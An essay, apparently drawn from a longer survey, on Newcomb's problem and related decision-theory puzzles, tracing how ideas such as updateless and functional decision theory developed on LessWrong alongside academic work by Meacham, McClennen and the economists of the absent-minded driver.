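# How decision theory moves between online alignment forums and academic philosophy

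## Newcomb's problem and the two communities that study it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Philosophers share the subject with economists and statisticians, and publish their work on it in refereed journals. Since 2008 a second group has been working on many of the same questions online, mainly on LessWrong, a site for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the more technical AI Alignment Forum. This group overlaps with the readership of the Effective Altruism Forum. Posts on the alignment forums appear without prior review, and readers discuss them in the comments.

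Both groups keep returning to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in the 1960s and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being with an extremely good record of predicting people's choices sets two boxes in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). The being has already made its prediction and set up the boxes, so nothing you do now will change what is inside. It put the $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left box B empty if it predicted that you would take both.

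Nozick tried the problem on friends and students and found that nearly all of them thought the answer obvious. Yet "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", he wrote in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. Gardner recalls in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* that his July 1973 column in *Scientific American* brought in so many letters that he asked Nozick to read them and respond. Newcomb himself favoured taking only box B.

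Philosophers now call a decision problem "Newcomb-like" when the agent's choice is correlated with something the agent cannot causally affect, usually a prediction.

### Two ways to value a choice

If the being is right 99 times in 100, whichever option people take, and you care only about the money, the two leading theories of rational choice support opposite choices.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that an agent should judge an act by what she should expect, given that she performs it. The value of an act A is

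V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O)

Here O is a possible outcome and u(O) is its utility, meaning how much the agent wants it, which in this case is just the number of dollars. P(O | A) is the probability of O conditional on A: how likely O is, once one takes it as given that she does A. The sign Σ is an instruction to work out the product for every possible outcome and add the results. Most people who take only B find it full, and most people who take both find it empty, so

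V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

With these sums, the being only needs to be more than 50.05% accurate for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff.

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should judge an act by what it would cause. The formula looks almost the same:

U(A) = Σ P_A(O) × u(O)

The difference is in the probability. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by a philosopher who thinks that CDT is right, describes the popular version: one asks how probable an outcome would be if the act were chosen. That is P_A(O). It leaves out whatever the act merely indicates. By the time you choose, the million is in box B or it is not, and your choice has no influence on which. Call your probability that it is there q. The value of q is the same whether you suppose yourself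 taking one box or two, so

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever q is. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that a causal decision theorist may well realise that box B will be empty, and would then refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play.

Since q drops out, one can make the same case without any probabilities.

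| | Box B holds the million | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the second row is better by $1,000, so philosophers say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning can fail when the act affects which column one is in. A student reasons badly in this way if she decides not to study because, whether she passes or fails, she would rather not have studied. EDT and CDT differ on what kind of connection between act and column undermines the argument. Correlation is enough under EDT, while CDT requires causal influence, which is absent in Newcomb's problem.

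### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so rational, a question the philosopher David Lewis used as the title of a paper. Most one-boxers receive $1 million and most two-boxers receive $1,000, as both groups knew beforehand.

The best-known reply is in James Joyce's 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the extra thousand, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel says she was never going to get the million, because the predictor knew what type she was, so the thousand was the most she could have had. Irene asks whether she wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits that she does but sees no contradiction, because she can envy Irene's better options without endorsing the choice Irene made.

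Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and blogger, quoted this exchange at length in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) and rejected it. He grants that a predictor could be unfair, for example by rewarding people for a gene or for deciding by a silly procedure, such as picking the last option in alphabetical order. But Newcomb's being pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they came to that choice, so Rachel envies a decision she was free to make herself. Yudkowsky wrote that "Rational agents should WIN", and by that standard, the only one that matters to him, a theory fails if it predictably leaves its followers poorer.

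Causal decision theorists do not accept that this makes the problem fair. Schwarz replies on their behalf that what an agent receives depends both on her act and on what is already in the opaque box, which is entirely outside her control. Two-boxers always do better than one-boxers who face the same contents, but one-boxers usually do better when people are compared by their histories. Neither side can show from neutral premises that its comparison is the right one. I suspect this is why the argument has not proved decisive after half a century, as Oesterheld and Conitzer say.

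Philosophers have kept trying to strengthen or weaken the argument. In Adam Elga's *Newcomb University*, a short comic dialogue, a causal decision theorist shows a visitor some outlets that give shocks only to experts in shock avoidance. The experts follow the best theory and put their fingers in, while children, animals and freshmen don't and go unharmed. Schwarz's *Poor one-boxers* takes the other side with a case in which two-boxers end up richer. In an endless row of copies of you, each copy first receives $1,000 if the previous one two-boxed and $100 if it one-boxed, and then faces a Newcomb problem with small sums. One-boxers finish with $100 or $200, and two-boxers with $1,010 or $1,110. Lewis had conjectured that nobody could build such a case, and Schwarz thinks that this one comes close. A one-boxer can object that this is a different sort of test because the extra money comes from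 a neighbour's choice, but the case is still a reason not to judge a theory simply by how rich its followers become.

The two camps agree that an agent who can fix her choice before the being makes its prediction should commit to taking one box, because at that stage her commitment causes the million to be there. This is called binding, or precommitment, and it first made the puzzle practically interesting to people who think about AI.

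### From a blog post to a research programme

Yudkowsky published his post on the blog Overcoming Bias on 31 January 2008, which is a convenient date for the start of the forum discussion. The post moved to LessWrong when that site opened the following year. In it, he explained that he worked on self-modifying AI. A program that can rewrite its own code can easily commit itself to a future choice, so an AI that two-boxes, and that considers in advance that it might face Newcomb's problem, will change itself into one that one-boxes. He wanted to know what sort of agent this process would produce in the end, and whether anyone could specify it formally.

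The predictor is also more realistic when the chooser is software. Schwarz says that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours, which is a fair reason for human beings not to worry about it. But Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that if the chooser is a deterministic program, a predictor with its source code can forecast the choice perfectly by running the program. Programs can also be copied. Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma, where the other copy's move plays the role of the opaque box. With the sentences Schwarz uses, they serve a year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better whatever the other copy does, so two causal agents confess and serve five years each, whereas two agents who expect the other's move to match their own stay silent and serve one.

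In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky tried to capture this by having the agent represent herself as a computation that may be running in several places. Two successors have lasted longer: updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, and functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later brought to philosophy journals.

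### Referees and votes

A philosopher with a new argument about Newcomb's problem sends it to a journal. If the editors think it worth considering, they send it to referees, who usually remain anonymous to the author. The referees may ask for several rounds of changes, each of which can take months. Most papers are rejected, and their authors start again at another journal. Schwarz puts the acceptance rate at highly ranked philosophy journals below 5%. He lists what referees look for: a significant point, clear writing, coherent arguments for the main claims, and a correct account of where the paper stands in the existing literature. The last requirement is the hardest on outsiders, who may not know that someone made a similar proposal thirty years ago, but it also keeps a field from repeating the same discoveries. Referee reports normally stay private, so only the author and the editors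 see a referee's careful objections to a rejected paper.

Authors publish directly on LessWrong. Readers vote posts up or down and object in the comments, sometimes within the hour, and authors can keep revising the text for years. Below each post, the site lists later posts that link to it, along with their scores. This list partly serves as a citation index. The one under Yudkowsky's 2008 post includes posts from as late as June 2026.

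Yudkowsky explained this preference by calling himself "an incredibly slow writer" in any format but blogging. He said that he had worked out a theory but shelved it because writing it up would take a small book, and that he would return to it only for the prospect of a PhD. The forum's readers therefore got the motivation for the theory in 2008 without the theory itself, which no journal would have printed. The post also mistakenly refers them to a volume containing "Newcomb's original essay". The essay is Nozick's, and the error, which a referee would probably have caught, was still there in 2026.

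### How opinion divides

The best figures for philosophers come from two surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. Respondents to the question "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" could accept an answer, lean towards one, or choose something else. The first survey, in 2009, covered 931 philosophers in 99 departments (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). The 2020 figures for philosophers as a whole are from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The forum figures come from LessWrong's surveys of its own readers. Carl Shulman's *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* (2013) compares the 2009 PhilPapers results with LessWrong's from 2012.

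| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% |

The philosophers' percentages for 2009 and 2020 are not directly comparable. The 2009 figures count everyone, including people who skipped the question or did not know the problem. The 2020 figures leave out 714 such people, 40% of all respondents, which raises the percentages for both answers. Two-boxing's lead hardly changed among the 470 respondents in the second survey from departments comparable to those of 2009, of whom 43% chose two boxes and 28% one. The lead seems to shrink in the full results because the second survey drew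 on a much wider range of departments. Specialists clearly favour two-boxing, but with samples of 31 and 48, the apparent rise from 61% to 73% could easily be noise.

Specialists and LessWrong readers clearly differ. Of the readers who picked a side, nine in ten picked one box. Shulman, a one-boxer himself, found this uncomfortable because one would normally defer to the experts. He considered whether his fellow readers were hedging, since with a million at stake against a thousand, even a modest suspicion that one-boxing is right might justify doing it. But when he polled them, a majority said they were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, so most were not hedging. He gave more weight to the arguments each group had been exposed to. Philosophical training is associated with a shift towards two-boxing, while nearly every LessWrong post on the subject had argued for one-boxing or assumed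 it. He thought that graduate students who read the computer-science work on programs that inspect each other's code would move towards one-boxing, but would not come close to the nine-to-one split on LessWrong.

Other populations fall in between. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein gathered all the polls they could find in *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* (2017). Most polls outside professional philosophy leaned towards one-boxing, and the largest came closest to an even split. Some readers suggested in the comments that two-boxers must think they can fool the predictor. That may be true of some people in a casual poll, but it can't explain why specialists two-box. Joyce accepts that a causal decision theorist would want to turn herself into a one-boxer before the prediction is made, which would make no sense if she thought she could fool the predictor.

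Researchers recently used LessWrong readers' old preference for one-boxing in a test of a language model's attitudes to decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that they trained the model, Kimi K2.6, in games much like the prisoner's dilemma between two copies, then gave it 130 questions. Twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. One question mentions that LessWrong readers in 2013 preferred one-boxing about nine to one, and asks the model to take this into account. After training, the model was slightly more inclined to dismiss those readers as "amateurs".

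People who take one box do not necessarily accept EDT, however. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of his one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. Many of them agreed, after some argument, that they would also leave the thousand behind if both boxes were transparent and they could see the million. EDT recommends taking both boxes then, because the agent learns nothing from the prediction that she cannot already see. The students were thinking about which commitment would have been best to make before the predictor examined them.

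## Updateless choice, proposed on LessWrong in 2009 and in a journal in 2010

Schwarz's students favoured *updateless* choice, in which the agent follows the policy that looked best before the present evidence came in. With transparent boxes, people who choose this way at least end up rich. In a case Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009, however, the updateless agent hands over money and gets nothing back.

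In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and very reliable predictor called Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know that the coin came up tails, paying simply costs you $100.

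Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. You hear of the game only after the coin has landed, so you could not have signed a contract forcing you to pay. Omega will never come back. The coin is deterministic, so even if there are parallel worlds, a version of you collects in hardly any of them. Nesov then asked whether paying is "an example of winning", which is an awkward question for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's slogan.

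EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem but agree here. As the forum's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, the agent refuses under either theory, even though she would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Once she knows the coin landed tails, she gives heads probability zero, and her act can neither cause nor indicate a payment in the heads case.

A Bayesian with an ordinary statistical problem never meets this conflict. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that if her prior probabilities are fixed independently of the problem, the plan that is best before she sees the data is still best afterwards. This depends on the usually unstated assumption that what she receives after one observation does not depend on what she would have done after another, and Omega violates that assumption. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC,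 ch.s 7 and 8)* calls the general requirement Dynamic Consistency: one can rationally choose a plan in advance if and only if one can rationally carry it out.

One of Nesov's readers soon tested the argument by proposing "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent needs an opinion about how common the two beings are even after Omega has turned up and No-mega has not, because she evaluates her policy from before she had that evidence. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, makes the same point with a demon who fills the opaque box for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. He sees no way to tell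 which disposition earns more without more information about the world.

Others had already thought of cases like Nesov's. Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* contains a more complicated one. Drescher joined the forum discussion and said that Nesov had made the point more clearly. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a version by Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In this version, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives her a gold coin if and only if she would have given a beggar a penny. Von Korff's rule was to choose a plan for all one's future decisions that maximises expected utility now, then stick to it. A traveller who follows this rule gives the beggar the penny.

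### Wei Dai's theory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early digital cash proposal, b-money, turned this attitude into a decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on 13 August 2009. He explained that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish timeless decision theory soon, so he had tried to combine the forum's ideas with a few of his own. Forum members came to call the result updateless decision theory (UDT).

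Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, which records all of its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output, Y, by working out what would follow if S returned Y on input X. The most immediate consequence is that any program that runs S on X will receive Y. There are also logical consequences, since a program that runs a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S will receive Y too, even if the two programs have never been in contact.

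Dai treats the physical world as a program too, one that runs S somewhere inside it. Since the agent does not know which program describes its world, it has a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways in which they might all run. Let E stand for one full set of histories, with one history for each program. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates P_Y(E), the probability of E if S returns Y on X. It then returns the output with the highest value of

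Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Dai's agent uses X to find the places where its answer makes a difference. It counts all of them, including those in worlds where nobody receives X but somebody predicts what S would do with it. A Bayesian would first use X to eliminate the worlds in which she could not have seen it, which Dai's agent never does.

Dai wrote out the counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent, S, starts with $100. (He swapped heads and tails; I keep Nesov's labels.) In the tails run, S chooses whether to give up the $100. In the heads run, a function predicts what S would have returned on tails, and the program adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". If the prediction is correct, an agent that pays finishes with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, the same figure as Nesov's,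 so S pays.

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, and Dai included an example to make this clear because the name can suggest otherwise. The agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw it must state a probability of red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. After one red ball, the answer with the best average score is 4/9, the same as the Bayesian answer. The agent finds this answer by working out what to say after each possible sequence of draws, without revising its probabilities for the orders in which the balls might come out.

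Dai acknowledged that the theory was incomplete. He could not explain how an agent should form beliefs about mathematical facts it cannot yet work out, such as the output of its own code, and assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would do this. He also did not know how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

In February 2010 he posted a fix for another problem. The agent in the first version chose an output only for the input it had received. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the inputs 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they give different answers. If each copy chooses separately, they have no way to coordinate their answers. The revised agent instead chooses a whole table of answers, one for each input. McAllister (2011) states this formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Without looking at any input, the agent finds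 the mapping f* from inputs to outputs that has the highest expected utility. When it receives X, it returns f*(X).

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached a similar rule from a debate about infinity. He published it in *Philosophical Studies* as *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010), but a draft with the same title and abstract is dated 20 May 2009, twelve weeks before Dai's post. Meacham cites only academic work and Dai's post does not mention him, so the two seem to have worked independently.

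Meacham was responding to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who published a puzzle called Satan's Apple in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10 units. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does with the others, because one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. So she takes them all and ends up with −9 units, as she could have foreseen.

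Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne thought this case showed only how useful binding is, not that decision theory was at fault. If Eve could bind herself in advance to stop after some finite number of pieces, she would do so and be fine. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

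He rejects it. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different decision problem, and good results there do not excuse bad results in the original. The excuse would work if no rule could save an Eve who cannot bind herself. Meacham therefore constructs one that does, in section 4.2 of the paper. He defines a *comprehensive strategy* as a function that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her current credences (degrees of belief), her current utilities and her available acts. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy CS is

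CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here w is a possible world, iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w, and ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows CS. Reading the supposition as ordinary conditional probability gives an evidential version of the theory, while reading it causally gives a causal version. In either case the agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present situation. In Satan's Apple, she may stop after a finite number of pieces without having bound herself to anything.

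Meacham defends the theory mostly in footnote 34, where he answers the objection that an agent should act on her current credences rather than her initial ones. He replies that her current credences do matter, because the strategy takes them as an input, and that insisting she maximise expected utility by those credences assumes that standard decision theory is right. This is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but it gives no independent reason to adopt the rule. Meacham says the rule is justified by how well its verdicts match intuition, which is weak support in counterfactual mugging, where people's intuitions conflict.

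He also admits that some of the theory's verdicts look wrong. One such verdict concerns an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking, but who expects to give in if she goes. The strategy "go and don't drink" has the highest value, so under the theory she should go to the bar.

### How close the two theories are

McAllister's mapping and Meacham's comprehensive strategy serve nearly the same purpose. Each assigns an act to every situation, and the agent evaluates the assignment using probabilities she does not revise. Under the evidential version of Meacham's theory, the agent pays if she initially gives enough weight to games like Omega's and not too much to No-mega's.

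The causal version of Meacham's theory can give a different answer from UDT. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined the world before the agent was born. Meacham observes that a causal decision theorist cannot influence this prediction even by binding herself, so she still takes both boxes. That version of his theory prescribes what she would have bound herself to do, so it also prescribes taking both. Dai's agent takes one box if the predictor worked out what S would return, whenever that happened.

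Dai also explains why copies should act alike. If two machines run equivalent code, their outputs must match on the same input, so an agent who chooses the code's output determines what both machines do. Meacham's agent chooses a strategy for herself over time, so in the evidential version another person's act matters only to the extent that her initial credences correlate it with her own. Footnote 34 sketches a "global" version, in which each agent plays her part in the best assignment of strategies to all possible agents. This version does much to coordinate agents, but it requires a single correct set of starting probabilities for everyone and doesn't address computation.

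Both theories need starting probabilities. Dai's programmer can write them into the code, but a human being has no programmer, and Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use whatever credences a person happened to have first. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences a person ought to have if she had no evidence. Few people could say what their ur-priors are, let alone work out what they imply about Omega and No-mega.

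### Resolute choice

Philosophers had been discussing less radical forms of the idea for decades. Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* defends *resolute choice*, the view that a rational agent can adopt a plan and later follow it because she adopted it, even if by then she would otherwise prefer to do something else. In the standard illustration, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him want to steer towards them. If he expects to give in, he has his sailors tie him to the mast, but a resolute Ulysses keeps to his planned course without being tied.

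David Gauthier defended a related view in his 1994 article "Assure and Threaten". Suppose you help me with my harvest today because I assure you I will help with yours next week. By then, I will already have what I wanted. Gauthier thought it rational for me to keep my word, provided that the whole plan leaves me better off than I would have been without it. He did not think it rational to carry out a threat that has failed, since that would leave me worse off than if I had never made it. By the same test, it seems irrational to pay Omega after tails.

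The usual form of resolute choice also doesn't cover Nesov's case. Meacham notes that McClennen, Gauthier and Michael Bratman (who wrote about intentions and plans) all rely on something the agent did earlier, such as making a plan or a commitment. Someone who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed has no earlier plan to stick to. Under cohesive decision theory and UDT, that person should still pay, because a plan to pay would have been best.

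Many philosophers reject even the milder view. When the time comes to act, the agent can no longer affect the past or the branches she did not reach. If she still prefers to deviate, it is hard to see why the old plan gives her a reason not to. If making the plan changed her preferences, she is just following her present preferences, as on any standard theory. Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice looks compelling to someone assessing the whole sequence, but the agent has to act from a different perspective. Schwarz accepts that an ideally rational agent might be able to bind herself and so end up taking one box, but he thinks she would then be blindly executing an earlier decision rather than *deciding* to take it.

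### The absent-minded driver

Economists came even closer to the updateless answer. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

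If he cannot randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, which has a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. He now wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

Randomising does not remove the conflict. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff at the bar is

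p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. With that plan he will reach the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so when he reaches an exit he should think it is the first with probability 0.6. If he then reconsiders p for this exit and any later one, the best value is 1/3. The only probability he would not revise in this way is p = 4/9, but that is a worse plan because its expected payoff, as calculated at the bar, is only about 1.19.

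Economists proposed several resolutions in the same issue of *Games and Economic Behavior*. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), denied that there was any paradox. They argued that the driver controls only what he does at the exit he has reached, and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to continue at the other exit with probability 2/3, continuing and turning off are equally good at this one, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Itzhak Gilboa got the same result by treating the driver as two separate agents. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that the danger of inconsistency is only apparent.

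In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein said they were still confused about the resolution. They saw no reason why a driver could not consider changing his behaviour at both exits, and thought that formal theory could only clarify the logic of the different approaches. They also imagined the driver consulting, at each exit, a program that takes the payoffs and computes the rational probability of turning off. This is very close to Dai's framing, but they used it to show that the best program depends on which test of rationality is applied.

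Dai discovered this literature a month after proposing UDT and borrowed a title from it for *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). His agent sticks to p = 2/3 because it looks for the best policy and never asks which exit it has reached. He wondered why professionals had not told the driver to remember or recompute his original plan. He suggested that they might have thought this too obvious to publish or too alien for human beings, or that they might not have been thinking about an AI that can rewrite its own decision procedure. He was working from the paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, but Piccione and Rubinstein had already stated the principle he was looking for, that someone who has chosen the best strategy need not check it again unless her information or preferences change. They regarded this principle as one half of the paradox.

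In the comments, forum readers repeated another part of the journal discussion. One of them found that the driver's expected payoff, as he would calculate it at an exit, peaks at about p = 0.53, and explained that this sum counts a trip past both exits twice. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern had examined the same effect in 1997, which makes the driver value his trip more highly at an exit than he did at the bar, even though he was certain to reach an exit. Another commenter wondered whether a blog with voting was a better way to do decision theory than peer-reviewed journals. Dai was less satisfied because, he said, UDT gave the right answer without using the probability of being at the first exit, which left an explanation missing.

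### Why UDT stayed on the forum

Dai had early doubts about publishing UDT. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was still called the Singularity Institute, he wrote that academics would most likely ignore the theory, or else might adopt it and drop its connection to the risks of AI. He saw a benefit if the institute kept "ownership" of the ideas and used them to draw attention to those risks, but he worried that people would instead take up decision theory for its interesting technical results. He described himself as confused and conflicted, since part of him just wanted someone to solve the puzzles. A colleague working on mathematical versions of UDT had given a lot of weight to Dai's opinion that publication might be dangerous, and had also tried to write an article but hated every paragraph.

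Years later, Dai asked on the forum why none of his ideas had a following in academia and why academics had not reinvented them. A commenter answered that UDT was not rigorous enough and had no published paper. The commenter quoted Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, who had said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that it was "a lot less clear exactly what these putative alternatives are supposed to be" than it is with CDT and EDT. She could not tell whether they were a real competitor or intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one.

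Dai largely agreed. He said that neither he nor anyone else had found a rigorous version without serious open problems. He also disliked writing academic papers, and once functional decision theory was in print, it seemed close enough to his own theory.

The commenter also disputed the premise of the question. He pointed to section 4.2 of Meacham's paper and to McClennen's resolute choice, which has its own section in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s introductory article on dynamic choice. Another reader said that LessWrong clearly had "blind spots" of its own, since supporters of one of its most popular ideas did not know the academic precedents. Dai accepted that Meacham's cohesive decision theory seems equivalent to an updateless form of EDT or CDT. But he thought it lacked the other half of UDT, the idea that one chooses the output of an algorithm. He also thought that no academic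 had combined the two halves before functional decision theory. Dai objected on the same grounds when another participant called Meacham's theory "basically original UDT".

Dai's narrower claim fits Meacham's text, which has no counterpart to the source code S. But Dai's original complaint was too strong, because the updateless half appeared in a good journal within a year of his post. It was easy to miss there, since Meacham introduced it as a counterexample to someone else's principle and discussed its wider interest in a footnote. The commenter who had cited Meacham thought this might explain why philosophers, too, rarely discuss it. He also questioned why philosophers should be so interested in Dai's particular combination when decision theories can differ in many other ways, and suggested that Dai might be wrong about which problems were open. Dai said he was trying to keep an open mind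 about that.

### Dai's doubts and recent work

By then Dai had become much less confident in UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that he was not sure it was "even on the right track". He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should have presented this line of work to philosophers as a set of new puzzles, seven of which he listed, rather than presenting functional decision theory as a clear advance.

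Dai's formula cannot represent the preferences of people who care especially about themselves, here and now, because its utility function is defined over the histories of whole worlds. Someone who has seen the coin land tails may want money for the person she actually is, and not care how another version of her would have done on heads. That helps to explain why paying Omega looks odd to many people, and Dai is not sure that they are wrong.

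In another puzzle, the argument about getting rich counts against UDT. Suppose most people in a population are UDT agents, a few are causal decision theorists, and nobody can tell which are which. They meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. If the UDT agents stay silent because most of their partners reason as they do, the causal decision theorists can confess and go free, so they do better than the UDT agents.

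Dai was more certain that people should build AIs that pay Omega than that human beings should pay. The commenter replied that these are separate questions, and that forum discussions often conflate them. *Coherent Care*, a LessWrong essay, distinguishes advice to an existing agent from the design of a new one, and argues that design gives a better definition of a decision problem. A designer can choose the whole policy before the agent sees anything, so she has an obvious reason to build a machine that pays. But if Omega asks the machine's owner for $100 of her own, she may still question what she would gain by paying. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people would find the forum's recommendations less absurd if they thought of them as cooperation with their past selves. This fits Ulysses better than it fits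 the person Omega asks to pay, because her past self never asked anything of her.

Researchers have begun to build part of this into learning systems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that compares whole policies at every step, scores each by its expected reward in the worst environment it considers possible, and samples its next action from the policy with the highest score. The agent passes both its policy and its action to the environment, so the environment can contain a predictor that responds to the policy. Unlike Dai's agent, it updates its beliefs after each observation.

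*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares decision theories by the average utility of the agents who follow them. One theory, abbreviated PDT, does best, assuming that the agents' models of their situation are correct and that following a theory affects their utility only through the acts it implies. The second assumption appears to exclude Schwarz's demon, who rewards people for what they would do in a different problem.

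## Functional decision theory at the journals

Soon after Dai posted his theory in 2009, he asked Yudkowsky why he had never mentioned that timeless decision theory (TDT) was mainly about logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as the output of a known program). Yudkowsky answered with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of ideas that a well-read person could use to rebuild the theory.

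An agent who follows TDT chooses as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she carries out. She models the world as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and adds nodes for the results of computations she has not finished. To assess an option, she sets the node for her own computation to that option and works out what changes further along the arrows. If a predictor or a copy of her runs the same computation, that predictor's or copy's result changes too.

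Some forum readers did not think a list of ingredients counted as a theory, and one called it vaporware. Yudkowsky replied that whenever he met one demand, his critics made another, asking him first to invent something, then to get it into a journal, then to produce prominent supporters. Another reader, who had solved one of TDT's open problems, made a better objection. This reader said that the posts gave an intuitive grasp of the theory but not enough detail for anyone to look for its flaws, and that a scientific publication should provide at least that much. Yudkowsky said he could have dressed the theory up in Greek letters, as he thought causal decision theorists had done with theirs, but that this would only have hidden the unfinished parts.

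Yudkowsky's long 2010 report did not settle the matter. In it, he argued that timeless decision theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, and that evidential and causal agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent in many problems if they could. But the report does not include the formal algorithm it promised. It has a note instead that the manuscript was cut off.

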